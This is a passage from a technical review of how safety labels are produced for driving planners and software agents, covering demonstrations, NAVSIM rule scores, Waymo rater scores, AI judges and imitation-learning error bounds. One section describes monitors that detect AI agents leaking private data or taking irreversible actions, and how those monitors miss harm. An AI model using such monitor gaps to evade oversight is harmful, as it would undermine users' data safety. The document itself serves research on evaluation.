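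An "unsafe" label of this kind has more evidence behind it than one in Robey and colleagues' layer, because the reference controller would have entered the labelled state and the expert did not. The paper cites a proof by Qadri and colleagues that an ideal version of the procedure identifies exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable. That version's labels would match the recovery definition of safety, even though the expert never demonstrated a failure.

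Real experts also skip states for reasons unrelated to danger. If the expert departs from the reference controller out of habit, the network learns that the path not taken is forbidden. In the simplest test, a robot had to drive around a circular obstacle. The demonstrations clustered near the obstacle, and the network also marked open space farther away as forbidden.

To measure the effect of labelling errors, the researchers also trained a barrier function on trajectories with true labels. For the pendulum, the inferred labels did about as well, with failures in 0.2% of runs against 0.6% with true labels. For a simulated car, they led to collisions in 1.8% of runs, against 0.3% with true labels. The hardest test was keeping a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, from hitting the ground. It crashed in 17.1% of runs with inferred labels and 1.5% with true labels. Slower training, without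 a shortcut used in the main experiments, reduced the 17.1% to 9.3%. The inferred labels were a large improvement over ROCBF, which crashed in 75% of runs, but they still caused at least six times as many crashes as true labels.

The results are also highly sensitive to the threshold, which the researchers set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the task. They recommend trying several values and keeping the one that performs best on validation data. Judging performance requires some way to recognise failure, but the method is designed for cases where failure is hard to specify.

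### Scoring trajectories in a replay

For a car in traffic, developers can write down what counts as bad driving and have a program check it. The benchmark introduced by *NAVSIM* (2024) does this with about 120 hours of recorded driving. At a recorded moment, a planner (a policy whose action is a path to follow) proposes a trajectory for the next four seconds. A program simulates the car along that trajectory in steps of a tenth of a second, while everyone else on the road repeats their recorded movements. It then computes the Predictive Driver Model Score, or PDMS, from five subscores:

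| Subscore | What it measures |
|---|---|
| NC | No collision for which the car is at fault: 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC | Drivable area compliance: 0 if the car leaves the road, otherwise 1 |
| EP | Progress along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely achieve |
| TTC | Time to collision: 0 if the car would soon hit something at its current speed and heading, otherwise 1 |
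| C | Comfort, judged by limits on acceleration and on how abruptly it changes |

The formula is

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}.$$

Hitting a pedestrian or leaving the road makes the whole score zero. A near miss lowers it much less. A trajectory that fails the time-to-collision test but has full progress and comfort scores 7/12, or 0.58. A car that stands still safely and comfortably when it could have moved on gets the same score. The score measures overall driving quality, so a developer who wants a safety label has to look at the subscores.

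The rules can also reveal bad demonstrations. *NAVSIM* leaves out scenes where the recorded human driver scores below 0.8, partly because such scores often come from annotation errors such as misplaced bounding boxes. A driver who fails the collision, road or time-to-collision test can score at most 0.58, so this filter removes every scene in which the human driver failed one of them. The human drivers' perfect marks on all three in the test set therefore result from this filtering, which also raised their average PDMS from 91% to 94.8%.

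### What a replay cannot label

The other cars in the replay don't react to the planner, which can make labels too harsh or too lenient. Suppose the planner turns across a junction where an oncoming driver would have slowed down to let it through. The replayed car keeps going and hits it, so a harmless manoeuvre scores zero. If the planner instead brakes sharply for no reason and the car close behind runs into it, *NAVSIM* does not count the collision as the planner's fault, so the dangerous braking can still get full marks for collision avoidance.

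The replay also ends after four seconds, and the planner chooses only once, so small errors can't build up. *S2Planner* (2026) notes that PDMS therefore doesn't measure how a planner behaves over a long drive, when it and others respond to each other. The original score also doesn't account for traffic lights and stop signs.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) addressed some of these gaps in a second version of the benchmark. Other vehicles now use a simple rule to adjust their speed to the car in front, although pedestrians still replay their recorded movements. The new score covers traffic lights, driving direction and lane keeping. A second stage tests the planner on computer-generated camera views from positions near the recorded path, as if the car had drifted.

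Cao and colleagues compared the scores of 83 planners with their results in a longer simulation where each planner kept making decisions. The correlation was 0.89 when the score included its second stage and 0.83 when it didn't. The score therefore ranks planners quite well, but these correlations don't measure how often it is right about a single trajectory, which is what matters for a training label.

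The second version also returns to using the human driver's behaviour to judge safety. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), which describes both versions of the benchmark, states that if the human broke a rule in a scene, the planner's subscore for that rule is set to 1, so the planner isn't penalised for breaking it there. Cao and colleagues want to avoid penalising annotation errors and sensible exceptions, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. But if the human ran a red light without consequence, the planner can also run it without penalty.

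### From scores to training targets

A demonstration shows one trajectory per scene. A simulator can score thousands, including crashes that nobody would want to record. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hydra-MDP++*, sampled 700,000 trajectories from a driving database and grouped them into a fixed set of typical ones. They simulated every trajectory in the set in every training scene and stored the subscores. A network that sees only the camera images then learns to predict them. If $\hat S_i^m$ is the simulator's score for trajectory $i$ on rule $m$ and $S_i^m$ is the network's prediction, the loss is

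$$-\sum_{m,i}\Big[\hat S_i^m \log S_i^m + (1-\hat S_i^m)\log(1-S_i^m)\Big].$$

A second loss rewards similarity to the human trajectory. On the road, the network has no simulator, so it predicts the scores of each trajectory in the set and picks the one with the best weighted combination of scores.

The network can learn only what the rules cover. Li, Li and colleagues noticed that planners trained on the original scores broke traffic rules, strayed from the lane centre and swerved when successive plans disagreed, so they added rules for traffic lights, lane keeping and consistency between plans.

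*Drive-JEPA* (2026) uses the scores to select the highest-scoring trajectories in each scene, then trains the planner on them as examples of good driving. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) drops human trajectories as training targets. Its planner, ZTRS, learns to give high probability to high-scoring trajectories among 16,384 candidates in each scene. Across NAVSIM's 103,000 training samples, that makes about 1.7 billion labelled trajectories, compared with 103,000 human ones. The candidates still come from recorded driving.

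On the second version's score, a planner trained to imitate humans reached 86.2 and ZTRS reached 85.3. A planner trained to imitate only the top-scoring trajectory in each scene reached 76.7. Many trajectories can be almost equally good, and training on only the best one leaves that information out. On a harder test with rare situations, ZTRS scored 45.5, against 41.7 for a comparable planner that used human demonstrations. Simulator labels seem most useful where human examples are scarce.

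A planner's total score can rise while its safety falls. When Li, Chang and colleagues trained ZTRS on the safety rules alone, its no-collision subscore was 98.6, but it made little progress. Training it on progress and comfort as well raised the total score but lowered the no-collision subscore to 97.8. *FlowR2A* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a planner that takes a desired score as input. Raising the target from 0.90 to 1.00 made the planner drive more aggressively, and its no-collision subscore fell from 98.9 to 98.0.

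The best planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) reached a PDMS of 94.6, close to the human score of 94.8. Its no-collision subscore was lower, at 99.1 compared with 100 for the humans in the filtered test set, but faster progress made up much of the difference.

Errors in the simulator also end up in the labels. *FlowR2A* describes a map made of adjoining polygons with small gaps between them. A car that crosses a gap can trigger a false violation, and the planner trains on it as if it were real. *FlowR2A* also reports that the original comfort rule passes almost every trajectory, so the comfort label carries very little information.

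### Cost, coverage and typical errors

The methods differ most in how they label an action nobody demonstrated. Behaviour cloning gives it no label, a barrier function fitted to demonstrations tends to label it unsafe, and a rule-based simulator labels it safe unless the action breaks a rule.

| Source of labels | What it costs | What it covers | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations alone | Expert time, or nothing extra if recordings exist | One action in each visited state | Lucky or risky actions count as safe |
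| Barrier function from demonstrations | Equations of motion, and samples that grow exponentially with the number of variables | The visited region and a layer around it | Safe states without data count as unsafe |
| Inverse constraint learning | Equations of motion, a reference controller and repeated simulation | States that the reference controller reaches | Safe states that the expert skipped count as unsafe, and some real hazards go unnoticed |
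| Rule scoring in a replay | Detailed maps, annotated recordings and computing time | Thousands of trajectories per scene, for a few seconds each | Hazards outside the rules count as safe, and other drivers' reactions are missing or simplified |

Labelling a safe action "unsafe" mostly makes a policy too cautious, but labelling an unsafe action "safe" can teach it to crash. Barrier methods are therefore the better choice when the dynamics are known and the system has few variables. City traffic has so many variables that these methods would need too many samples, so developers rely on demonstrations and rule scores instead. *Hydra-MDP++* combines the two, so that the rules can catch mistakes in the demonstrations and the demonstrations can discourage strange trajectories that score well. Neither will flag a risky manoeuvre that is common among human drivers and breaks no rule, so someone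 has to rate the trajectory or mark the failure in the camera images.

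## How reliable are labels from human raters and AI judges?

Human raters can judge situations that no rule covers. A rule-based score such as PDMS needs the position of everything the car might hit, which is hard to define for a flock of birds. PDMS also gives zero to a car that leaves the road to avoid a crash. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) cite such problems in *WOD-E2E* as reasons to use human ratings in a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. But a rating depends on which trajectories the raters see and what they deduct points for. A formula then has to extend their scores to trajectories that nobody rated, which adds further errors.

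### From 6.4 million miles to a rating

The dataset contains 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long and chosen because something unusual happens. In a case study of the selection method, Xu and colleagues started with 6,391,012 miles of driving. Automatic rules and a language model that can read images searched for scenarios such as roadworks, cyclists losing control and furniture on the road, and found matches in 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. People reviewed the matches and kept 30%, or about 0.03% of the original driving. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the web page for a competition based on the dataset, gives the share as 0.003%, but the mileage supports 0.03%.

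For each recording, a labeller watches the whole video, works out what the car should have done and picks a critical moment. This is the earliest frame in which the cameras clearly show the event, although the instructions also ask for a frame in which the car has already begun to respond. Because the labeller has watched the whole video, they know how the scene turned out, whereas a planner has only the images up to the critical moment.

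A motion-prediction model then generates up to 64 trajectories for the next five seconds. A program groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and usually passes fewer than 12 to the raters. The raters select three, at least one of which they must consider appropriate. Their software shows how each trajectory would fit with the recorded movements of other road users. As in NAVSIM's replay, those road users don't react to the new trajectory, so raters have to imagine their reactions.

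Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct 2 for a violation of safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. A trajectory with one safety violation therefore scores 8, the same as one with both unnecessary braking and inefficient driving. The standard deduction is also the same for a collision as for a near miss.

Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum score for a trajectory to be "safe and feasible". Under the standard deductions, a trajectory with a near miss and a late reaction would still pass. Raters may deduct more when several faults occur together, and they decide how much. The total score doesn't show which deductions were made, so anyone who wants a safety label from these ratings would need that information too.

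### Scoring a trajectory nobody rated

A planner's trajectory will rarely match one of the three rated ones exactly. The Rater Feedback Score, or RFS, therefore borrows a rating from a nearby trajectory. Suppose the rated trajectory has score $s$, and the planner's position differs from it by $\Delta_{\text{lng}}$ along the direction of travel and $\Delta_{\text{lat}}$ to the side. The score is

$$s \times 0.1^{\max\left\{\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{lng}}}{\tau_{\text{lng}}},\, \frac{\Delta_{\text{lat}}}{\tau_{\text{lat}}}\right) - 1,\; 0\right\}}.$$

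The tolerances $\tau$ are 4 m lengthways and 1 m sideways at 3 seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m at 5 seconds. They apply in full if the rated trajectory starts at 11 m/s (40 km/h) or more, and are halved if it starts below 1.4 m/s. For each time, the formula uses the best result from the three rated trajectories. The final RFS is the average of these two results, with a minimum of 4.

If a rated trajectory scores 9 and starts at 15 m/s, a prediction 0.9 m to its side at 3 seconds is within the tolerance and also scores 9. A prediction 1.2 m to the side scores $9 \times 0.1^{0.2}$, or about 5.7. The formula doesn't account for direction, so a prediction shifted 0.9 m towards a cyclist gets the same score as one shifted 0.9 m the other way.

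The lengthways tolerance is so wide that a trajectory that ends in a crash can score as well as one that stops in time. In the earlier example, a car 40 m from a wall brakes at 3 m/s² from 15 m/s and stops with 2.5 m to spare. If raters give this trajectory a 10, a planner that proposes braking at 2.5 m/s² also gets 10. Its trajectory is 2.25 m further along after 3 seconds and 6.25 m further along after 5, and both differences are within the tolerance. But the car would need 45 m to stop, so it would hit the wall at 5 m/s (18 km/h). Waymo says it widened this tolerance because cameras measure depth imprecisely. That is a good reason not to penalise small differences in distance, but such differences can still determine whether the car crashes.

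The minimum score of 4 also removes information about very bad driving. In one example from Xu and colleagues, every rated trajectory turns left and the planner turns right, which scores 4. Under the same formula, an exact copy of a trajectory that raters scored 1 would also get 4. Waymo's competition page describes a different calculation, which matches a prediction to the closest rated trajectory instead of the one that gives the best score, and applies the minimum only outside the tolerances. If a trajectory rated 9 and one rated 5 are close together, the rating a prediction gets can depend on the matching rule.

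Some evidence still supports RFS. The conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), tested it in a supplement by making a simulated car follow trajectories scored by RFS while other vehicles reacted. It then ranked the trajectories by outcomes such as collisions, leaving the road and progress. RFS picked the same best trajectory as the simulator 82% of the time, compared with 51% for average displacement error, which measures only the distance from a reference trajectory. Human ratings therefore seem to add useful information. However, picking the best of several trajectories is easier than deciding whether any one of them is safe, because even the best one may be dangerous.

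Developers also train planners on this score. Poutine, a planner built on a vision-language model, was trained by reinforcement learning with RFS as the reward, and Xu and colleagues credit that choice for much of Poutine's improvement on the benchmark. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that such training may overfit to a metric's thresholds. RFS doesn't penalize a planner for drifting to the edge of a tolerance, even if the hazard is on that side.

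### A second opinion on the same scenes

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined 151 scenes from the dataset with a method called FluidTest. Annotators compared a planner's trajectory with the recorded one and, instead of giving a score, decided whether the difference introduced an additional threat, answering yes, no or not sure. Language-model agents then matched the threats to a list of 32 types based on California's driver handbook, and people reviewed the cases the agents left undecided.

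In the final results, 65% of Poutine's trajectories and 51% of those from RAP, another planner, had an additional threat. When Sun and colleagues sorted trajectories into ten groups by RFS, 40% of those in the highest-scoring group had an additional threat.

They describe three planner trajectories that they consider dangerous despite a perfect RFS of 10. In one scene, the recorded car yields to a cyclist, but the planner does not. In another, the recorded car stays still for five seconds while the planner creeps into a junction with crossing traffic. In both scenes, the trajectory that raters had given a 10 makes the same choice as the planner, so they are disagreeing with the original raters. In the third, the trajectory rated 10 turns left correctly, but the planner heads for the edge of the road. The error there came from the formula, which treated the two paths as close enough to earn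 the same score.

No one drove these alternative trajectories, so there is no observed outcome to show which group of raters was right about the cyclist. The two groups also answered different questions. Waymo's raters could give full marks to a trajectory unlike the recorded one, since there is often more than one good way to drive. FluidTest's annotators looked for anything meaningfully worse than the recording, including possible future risks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* says that preference labels in general depend on the instructions to raters and how the scenario is framed.

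Like the second version of NAVSIM, FluidTest doesn't penalise a planner for copying a risky action in the recording. The recordings come from both human and autonomous driving, so the "expert" the planner is compared with may be a machine.

### How often raters agree

Five people, including three researchers on the project, labelled Poutine's trajectories for FluidTest. The researchers' labels overlapped in 79.31% of cases, excluding those marked "not sure", and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A kappa of 0.71 is good for a judgement about possible risks, but the researchers still disagreed about a substantial minority of trajectories.

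The two annotators from outside the project were less consistent. They found it hard to judge how a car would move by looking at a line drawn over camera images. Some of the disagreements that Sun and colleagues show arose because annotators interpreted the road differently. For example, some thought a road was one-way and saw no danger in a planner drifting left. Others overlooked a drift towards traffic cones.

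The researchers' own labels were also noisier at first. Only one of them knew the full list of threats and the reasoning behind the labels, and the other two initially performed more like the outsiders. Their consistency improved once the instructions included more examples. The outsiders did not get this training, so their results don't show that only specialists can do the task. But people who study the same examples may also learn the same mistakes. Agreement among them shows that they apply a convention consistently, but showing that the convention predicts harm would require evidence from outcomes.

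The 65% figure is also not a crash rate, because the 32 listed threats include driving too slowly, drifting within a lane and hesitating during a merge. The table separates these faults of driving quality from collision threats, which cover plausible future collisions as well as visible overlaps.

| Planner | Any additional threat | Collision threat | Driving-quality threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine (re-implemented) | 65% | 17% | 33% |
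| RAP | 51% | 9% | 29% |
| VMA | 53% | 16% | 28% |

Poutine's developers had released neither code nor a trained model, so Sun and colleagues built their own version, which had a similar RFS but may make different mistakes. They included their own planner, VMA, as an additional test. They also removed scenes with an obviously uncertain future, a recorded car that held its speed, or serious camera errors, so the sample was not random. Removing uncertain scenes probably made agreement easier, and removing constant-speed ones may have raised the threat rates.

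Sun and colleagues also argue that FluidTest identifies difficult scenes more reliably than RFS because different planners tend to fail in the same ones, but their comparison gives this claim little support. The scenes where Poutine had an additional threat included 73% of those where RAP did, while the two planners' worst 10% of scenes by RFS overlapped by only 25%. However, FluidTest flagged more than half of the scenes for Poutine, so much of the 73% overlap would occur by chance. When the researchers took the worst half of scenes by RFS, the overlap rose to 70%. The cyclist and junction examples are better evidence of a problem with RFS.

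### AI judges in driving

Rating trajectories takes people's time, so some developers have a model draft the labels. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for 20,000 driving clips in *nuReasoning*. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled alternatives to the recorded action as "safe", "suboptimal" or "unsafe". Human experts agreed with 76.11% of these annotations. They then corrected errors and excluded cases they couldn't resolve, but the labels are still judgements about actions that nobody took.

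The model also generated explanations of why the recorded car acted as it did, and was instructed to treat the recorded trajectory as the truth. If the camera images or traffic lights seemed to conflict with that trajectory, the model had to interpret the scene so that the trajectory made sense. If the recorded car ran a red light, this instruction could lead the model to describe the light as green. Experts checked the explanations against the scene, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that human review can't remove all bias from the model or from hindsight.

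Adding the annotations of alternative actions to one planner's training still raised its overall score from 70.91 to 72.04. Its score for staying on the drivable area rose from 94.08 to 95.36, but its score for avoiding at-fault collisions barely changed, from 96.25 to 96.24.

Tests of AI judges often leave out the hardest cases. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests a judge on pairs of trajectories for which GPT-4 chose the better one and people verified the choice. The researchers then removed pairs without a clear preference, leaving 862. Removing a pair makes sense when it has no correct answer, but the judge's measured accuracy then applies only to clear cases.

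Sun and colleagues trained small models to predict their annotators' answers and reported accuracies of 79% to 83%. After they removed scenes on which the annotators disagreed, one of the models reached 100% on held-out examples. That score means the model reproduced the annotators' shared judgement, but the test left out the disputed scenes, where a developer most needs help. Without special training, ChatGPT 5.4-Mini caught only 8% of the threats.

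### Labelling each step of a software agent

Software agents have a similar problem with context. An agent might read customer emails, save the details to a file and then send a summary to the wrong people. Each step can look normal, but together the steps leak private data. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) therefore labels each step by what the agent has done so far. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and programming tasks, which produced 357 traces (records of an agent's steps) with 2,947 steps.

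Their labels combine three facts:

- the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, from none to passwords and other credentials
- the most powerful tool it has used, from reading files to contacting a network
- whether its actions can be undone

Fixed rules based on tool names and file sensitivity determine these facts for 85% of steps. Claude Haiku, a smaller language model, handles the other 15%, where the rules don't apply. Twelve further rules convert the facts into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, reading credentials is "elevated". If the agent has also contacted a network and its actions are irreversible, the level becomes "violated".

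Rule-based labels are easy to produce and consistent, but they don't account for the content of an action. If an agent reads private data, removes every personal detail and emails the result, the rules can still record a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate. All 100 traces from research and communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3% of debugging traces. Some of that difference may arise because communication tasks require sending something more often.

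The rules can also miss harm, because they detect leaks much better than destruction. If an agent that has read nothing sensitive runs a command that permanently deletes important files, none of the first 11 rules applies, so the last one labels the step "safe".

These flaws matter when a test uses the same labels as its correct answers. Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that uses the three facts and the type of task to estimate how likely a violation is within the next few steps. It detected 94.7% of violating traces and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Claude Haiku, judging one step at a time, detected 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these rates to 57.9% and 47.1%.

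The judge's weak result is partly expected, since a single step can't reveal a leak that depends on earlier ones. The monitor also has an advantage because it uses the same facts that define a violation. If the judge correctly accepts an email because its contents are harmless, the test may count that as a miss. The test was also small, with 38 violating traces and 34 safe ones.

### Execute, ask or refuse

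Many actions are acceptable only if the user wants them. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) therefore replaces "safe" and "unsafe" with three labels. "Execute" covers actions such as reading a record or making a small, clearly defined change. "Ask" applies when the action could be fine but something is missing or uncertain, such as the amount of a payment or which of two identically named files to delete. "Refuse" covers actions that are unacceptable whatever the user wants, including stealing credentials and destroying audit records.

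Two language models independently labelled each step using 14 written criteria. The researchers settled disagreements between the models and checked the whole test set, reporting 92% human agreement. The models saw the task, earlier steps and the proposed action, but not what happened afterwards, so they had the same information as a guard that must decide before the action runs. Waymo's raters, and the model that explained the recorded driving for Huang and colleagues, knew what happened afterwards.

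The correct label for an action can depend on the user. A routine change to a database is normally labelled "execute", but the label becomes "ask" if the user's saved preferences require confirmation before permanent changes. An action that would normally need confirmation becomes "execute" if the user has already approved that kind of work. Chen and colleagues tested models on pairs of examples that differed only in whether they included saved preferences and had different correct labels. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 72.5% of the versions without preferences and 56.5% of those with them. Safety Sentry, a small guard model trained on the new labels, scored 88.4% and 87.0%.

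On the full test set, Safety Sentry reached 91.0% accuracy, while the strongest general-purpose models scored about 70% to 73%. Part of its advantage probably comes from familiarity with the dataset's criteria for labelling actions. On an email service excluded from training, it scored 85.4%, only 4.5 percentage points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. A general-purpose model that asks for confirmation more often than the labels require may be making a mistake, or it may be applying a different standard for what needs confirmation.

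### A low error rate can swamp rare hazards

Even a labeller who is right 99% of the time can produce mostly false alarms if hazards are rare. Suppose that 0.03% of recorded actions are unsafe, the same share as the unusual driving in Waymo's case study. The real share is probably lower, because drivers handle many unusual situations well. Among a million actions, 300 would be unsafe and 999,700 safe. If the labeller is 99% accurate on both kinds, they would correctly flag 297 unsafe actions and wrongly flag 9,997 safe ones.

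A labeller with a 1% error rate on both kinds catches 297 unsafe actions and misses 3. The same labeller also marks 9,997 safe actions as "unsafe". Only 297 of the 10,294 "unsafe" labels are correct, or 2.9%. In general, if $p$ is the share of unsafe actions, $r$ the share of them that the labeller catches and $f$ the share of safe actions wrongly flagged, the proportion of "unsafe" labels that are correct is

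$$\frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}.$$

Overall accuracy can make a useless labeller look better than a careful one. A labeller that marks every action "safe" misses every hazard, but makes only 300 errors in a million actions, compared with 10,000 for the labeller above. A developer therefore needs to know the error rates on safe and unsafe examples separately.

The mix of examples in a test also affects the result. In Safety Sentry's test set, 27.7% of actions have the label "refuse". If such actions are much rarer in everyday office work, false alarms will make up a larger share of the guard's refusals there, even with the same error rates.

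Searching for unusual cases before labelling reduces the problem. In Waymo's case study, people kept 30% of the automatic matches. If 30% of the examples sent to a labeller were unsafe, the same 1% error rates would make about 98% of the "unsafe" labels correct. But raters never see hazards that the search misses, and the case study didn't measure how many unusual events the search failed to find.

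Using several raters can also help. If three raters each have a 1% error rate and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote reduces the false alarms in the example from 9,997 to about 298. Roughly half of the "unsafe" labels would then be correct. The benefit is smaller when raters share mistakes. If two of the three mistake a two-way road for a one-way road, they will outvote the one who reads it correctly. Two language models can also make the same mistake. Outside the test set, Chen and colleagues' procedure sent labels to a person only when the models disagreed, so a person would not have checked those shared mistakes.

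## Why does a policy that copies safe actions reach unlabelled states?

Even when every safety label in a dataset is correct, a cloned policy's small errors can take it to states the expert never visited, where the dataset has no labels. How far it strays depends on whether later steps shrink or enlarge those errors.

### One early mistake

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the loss from errors in copying an expert can grow with the square of the task's length. The argument is easiest to follow when the policy picks from a short list of actions, because each choice then either matches the expert's or doesn't.

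Suppose the task lasts $T$ steps, and each step has a penalty between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert at step $t$ in a state the expert reached, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps.

1. Until its first mistake, the policy has acted exactly as the expert would have, so it is in a state the expert could have reached. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$.
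2. After the mistake, the policy may be in a state with no label. In the worst case it never recovers, and every step from $t$ onwards costs 1 more than it would have cost the expert. There are $T-t+1$ such steps, which is at most $T$.
3. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could occur gives the bound, where $J$ is the expected total cost:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

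If $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the policy would make an average of 0.1 mistakes per run on the expert's states. The bound allows an average of up to 10 failed steps per run, a hundred times as many. In the worst case, the policy makes a mistake at the first step of one run in ten and fails for all 100 steps of that run, while the other nine runs have no mistakes. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the first sum gives an average of about 5 failed steps per run.

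Some tasks come close to this. Ross and colleagues cite the example of a model that predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The previous item is always correct in training, but in use it is the model's own prediction. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$, their formula gives 4.7 mistakes per run.

The bound is much lower when mistakes are easy to repair. Let $u$ be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Drifting 20 cm within a lane has a small $u$, because the expert can steer back, while coasting past the last point where the brakes could stop the car has a large $u$. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, provided that $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the states the policy itself visits. With $u = 3$, the bound falls from 10 to 0.3. To measure that error rate, someone has to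 ask the expert what to do in the states the policy visits, which is the idea behind the data-collection method DAgger.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give a limit on the extra cost that uses the error rate only on the expert's states. If the policy visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does, the extra cost is at most the smaller of $TCu\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$. With $C = 5$ and $u = 3$, that is 1.5 costly steps. If the policy reaches a state that the expert never visits, no finite $C$ meets this condition, and the limit is $T^2\varepsilon$, or 10 costly steps.

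### Drift

A learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly, so counting mistakes makes little sense for continuous actions. The size of each error matters, and so does what happens to it afterwards. Let $e_t$ be a car's distance from the centre of its lane. Suppose each step multiplies the existing offset by $a$ and adds a new copying error $\delta$:

$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \delta, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad e_t = \delta\,\frac{a^t-1}{a-1}\quad\text{if } e_0 = 0 \text{ and } a \neq 1.$$

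With a copying error of 1 cm per step, the offset develops as follows:

| Steps | $a = 0.9$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 cm | 10 cm | 16 cm |
| 25 | 9.3 cm | 25 cm | 98 cm |
| 50 | 9.9 cm | 50 cm | 11.6 m |

At $a = 0.9$ the offset settles near $\delta/(1-a)$, or 10 cm. At $a = 1.1$ the car is still within a metre of the centre after 25 steps, but after 50 it is 11.6 m away, far off the road. More accurate copying helps little when $a = 1.1$, since halving $\delta$ delays that 11.6 m offset by only about seven steps.

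The value of $a$ depends on the policy as well as the car. Suppose an offset would stay constant if nobody steered. A policy that steers back by a tenth of the offset at each step gives $a = 0.9$, and one that steers a tenth further out gives $a = 1.1$. An expert who always stays exactly in the centre never shows how to respond to an offset, so both policies fit the recordings equally well.

### Systems that settle by themselves

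It would be reasonable to expect no such trouble in a system that settles down without any steering, as a ball does in a bowl. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the errors of a copied policy can grow exponentially even there. Their system is stable in a strong sense. If two runs start in different states but receive the same actions, the gap between them shrinks exponentially:

$$\|s_{t+1}-s'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{\,t}\,\|s_1-s'_1\|, \qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

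The effect of a difference in actions fades at the same rate whether the expert controls the system or nobody does. The dynamics and the expert are deterministic and smooth. The learner has $n$ recorded runs, doesn't know the dynamics and can't experiment.

The result covers learned policies that Simchowitz and colleagues call "simple". A simple policy's action depends only on the current state and changes smoothly with it. The policy may add random noise, but the noise must have the same distribution in every state. An ordinary neural network with smooth responses, trained on squared error, is simple in this sense.

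Let $\varepsilon_n$ be a copying error that a good algorithm can achieve on the expert's states, up to a constant. It shrinks as $n$ grows. For any algorithm that produces simple policies, the family of systems in the proof contains one on which the extra cost in use is at least

$$c\,\min\Big\{1.05^{\,T}\,\varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $L$ limits how steeply the policy's action can change with the state, and $M$ limits how quickly that slope can change. Over 100 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 131. If doubling the number of demonstrations halves $\varepsilon_n$, the number must double for every 14 steps added to the task to keep this lower bound the same.

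The bound holds for any method of learning from the recordings, including offline reinforcement learning, which also uses recorded rewards. However, it is a worst-case result, so it shows only that some well-behaved systems have this problem. Most real systems may not.

### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems, A and B, each with two coordinates that rest at zero. Near the resting point, each expert's recordings contain only states in which the first coordinate is exactly zero. In those states, the two systems move the same way and their experts take the same actions, so the recordings don't show which system the learner is controlling.

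The systems respond differently when the first coordinate is not zero. For one choice of the construction's parameter, system A multiplies this offset by 1.25 at each step. But the offset also disturbs the second coordinate, which pushes the first back toward zero, so the system settles if left alone. In system B, the offset changes sign at each step and shrinks to 0.94 of its previous size.

Both experts cancel the influence of the second coordinate on the first. The recordings show this, so the learner copies it. In system A, this removes the influence that kept the offset from growing. Expert A compensates with an action of −1.25 times the offset, while expert B applies +0.94 times the offset. The recordings include neither response, so the learner has to pick some multiple $k$ of the offset as its action. At each step, system A then multiplies the offset by $1.25 + k$ and system B multiplies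 it by $k - 0.94$.

The offset shrinks in system A only if $k$ is between −2.25 and −0.25, and in system B only if $k$ is between −0.06 and 1.94. These ranges don't overlap, so no value of $k$ works for both. The best compromise, about −0.16, makes the offset grow by 9% per step in either system.

The learner could avoid this by not copying how the expert handles the second coordinate, but then it would make a large error on recorded states. If it knew the dynamics, it could choose the right response.

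The first offset comes from an ordinary copying error. Half the runs start in a separate region, where the expert's action is a complicated function of the state. The expert reaches exactly zero from there, but the learner misses slightly. The recordings contain no examples of correcting this miss because the expert never makes it.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a four-dimensional version of the problem. They trained policies on 8,192 recorded runs and measured how far the first coordinate strayed from zero over up to 32 steps. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the deviation when the policy was run grew during training, even as the error on held-out recordings fell. Taking random actions or no action produced larger deviations than the learned policies at first, but these didn't build up, and they ended smaller than those of every learned policy in the comparison. Doing nothing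 worked well partly because the system comes to rest by itself and the test measured only deviation. It didn't require the policy to reach a goal, as driving to a destination does.

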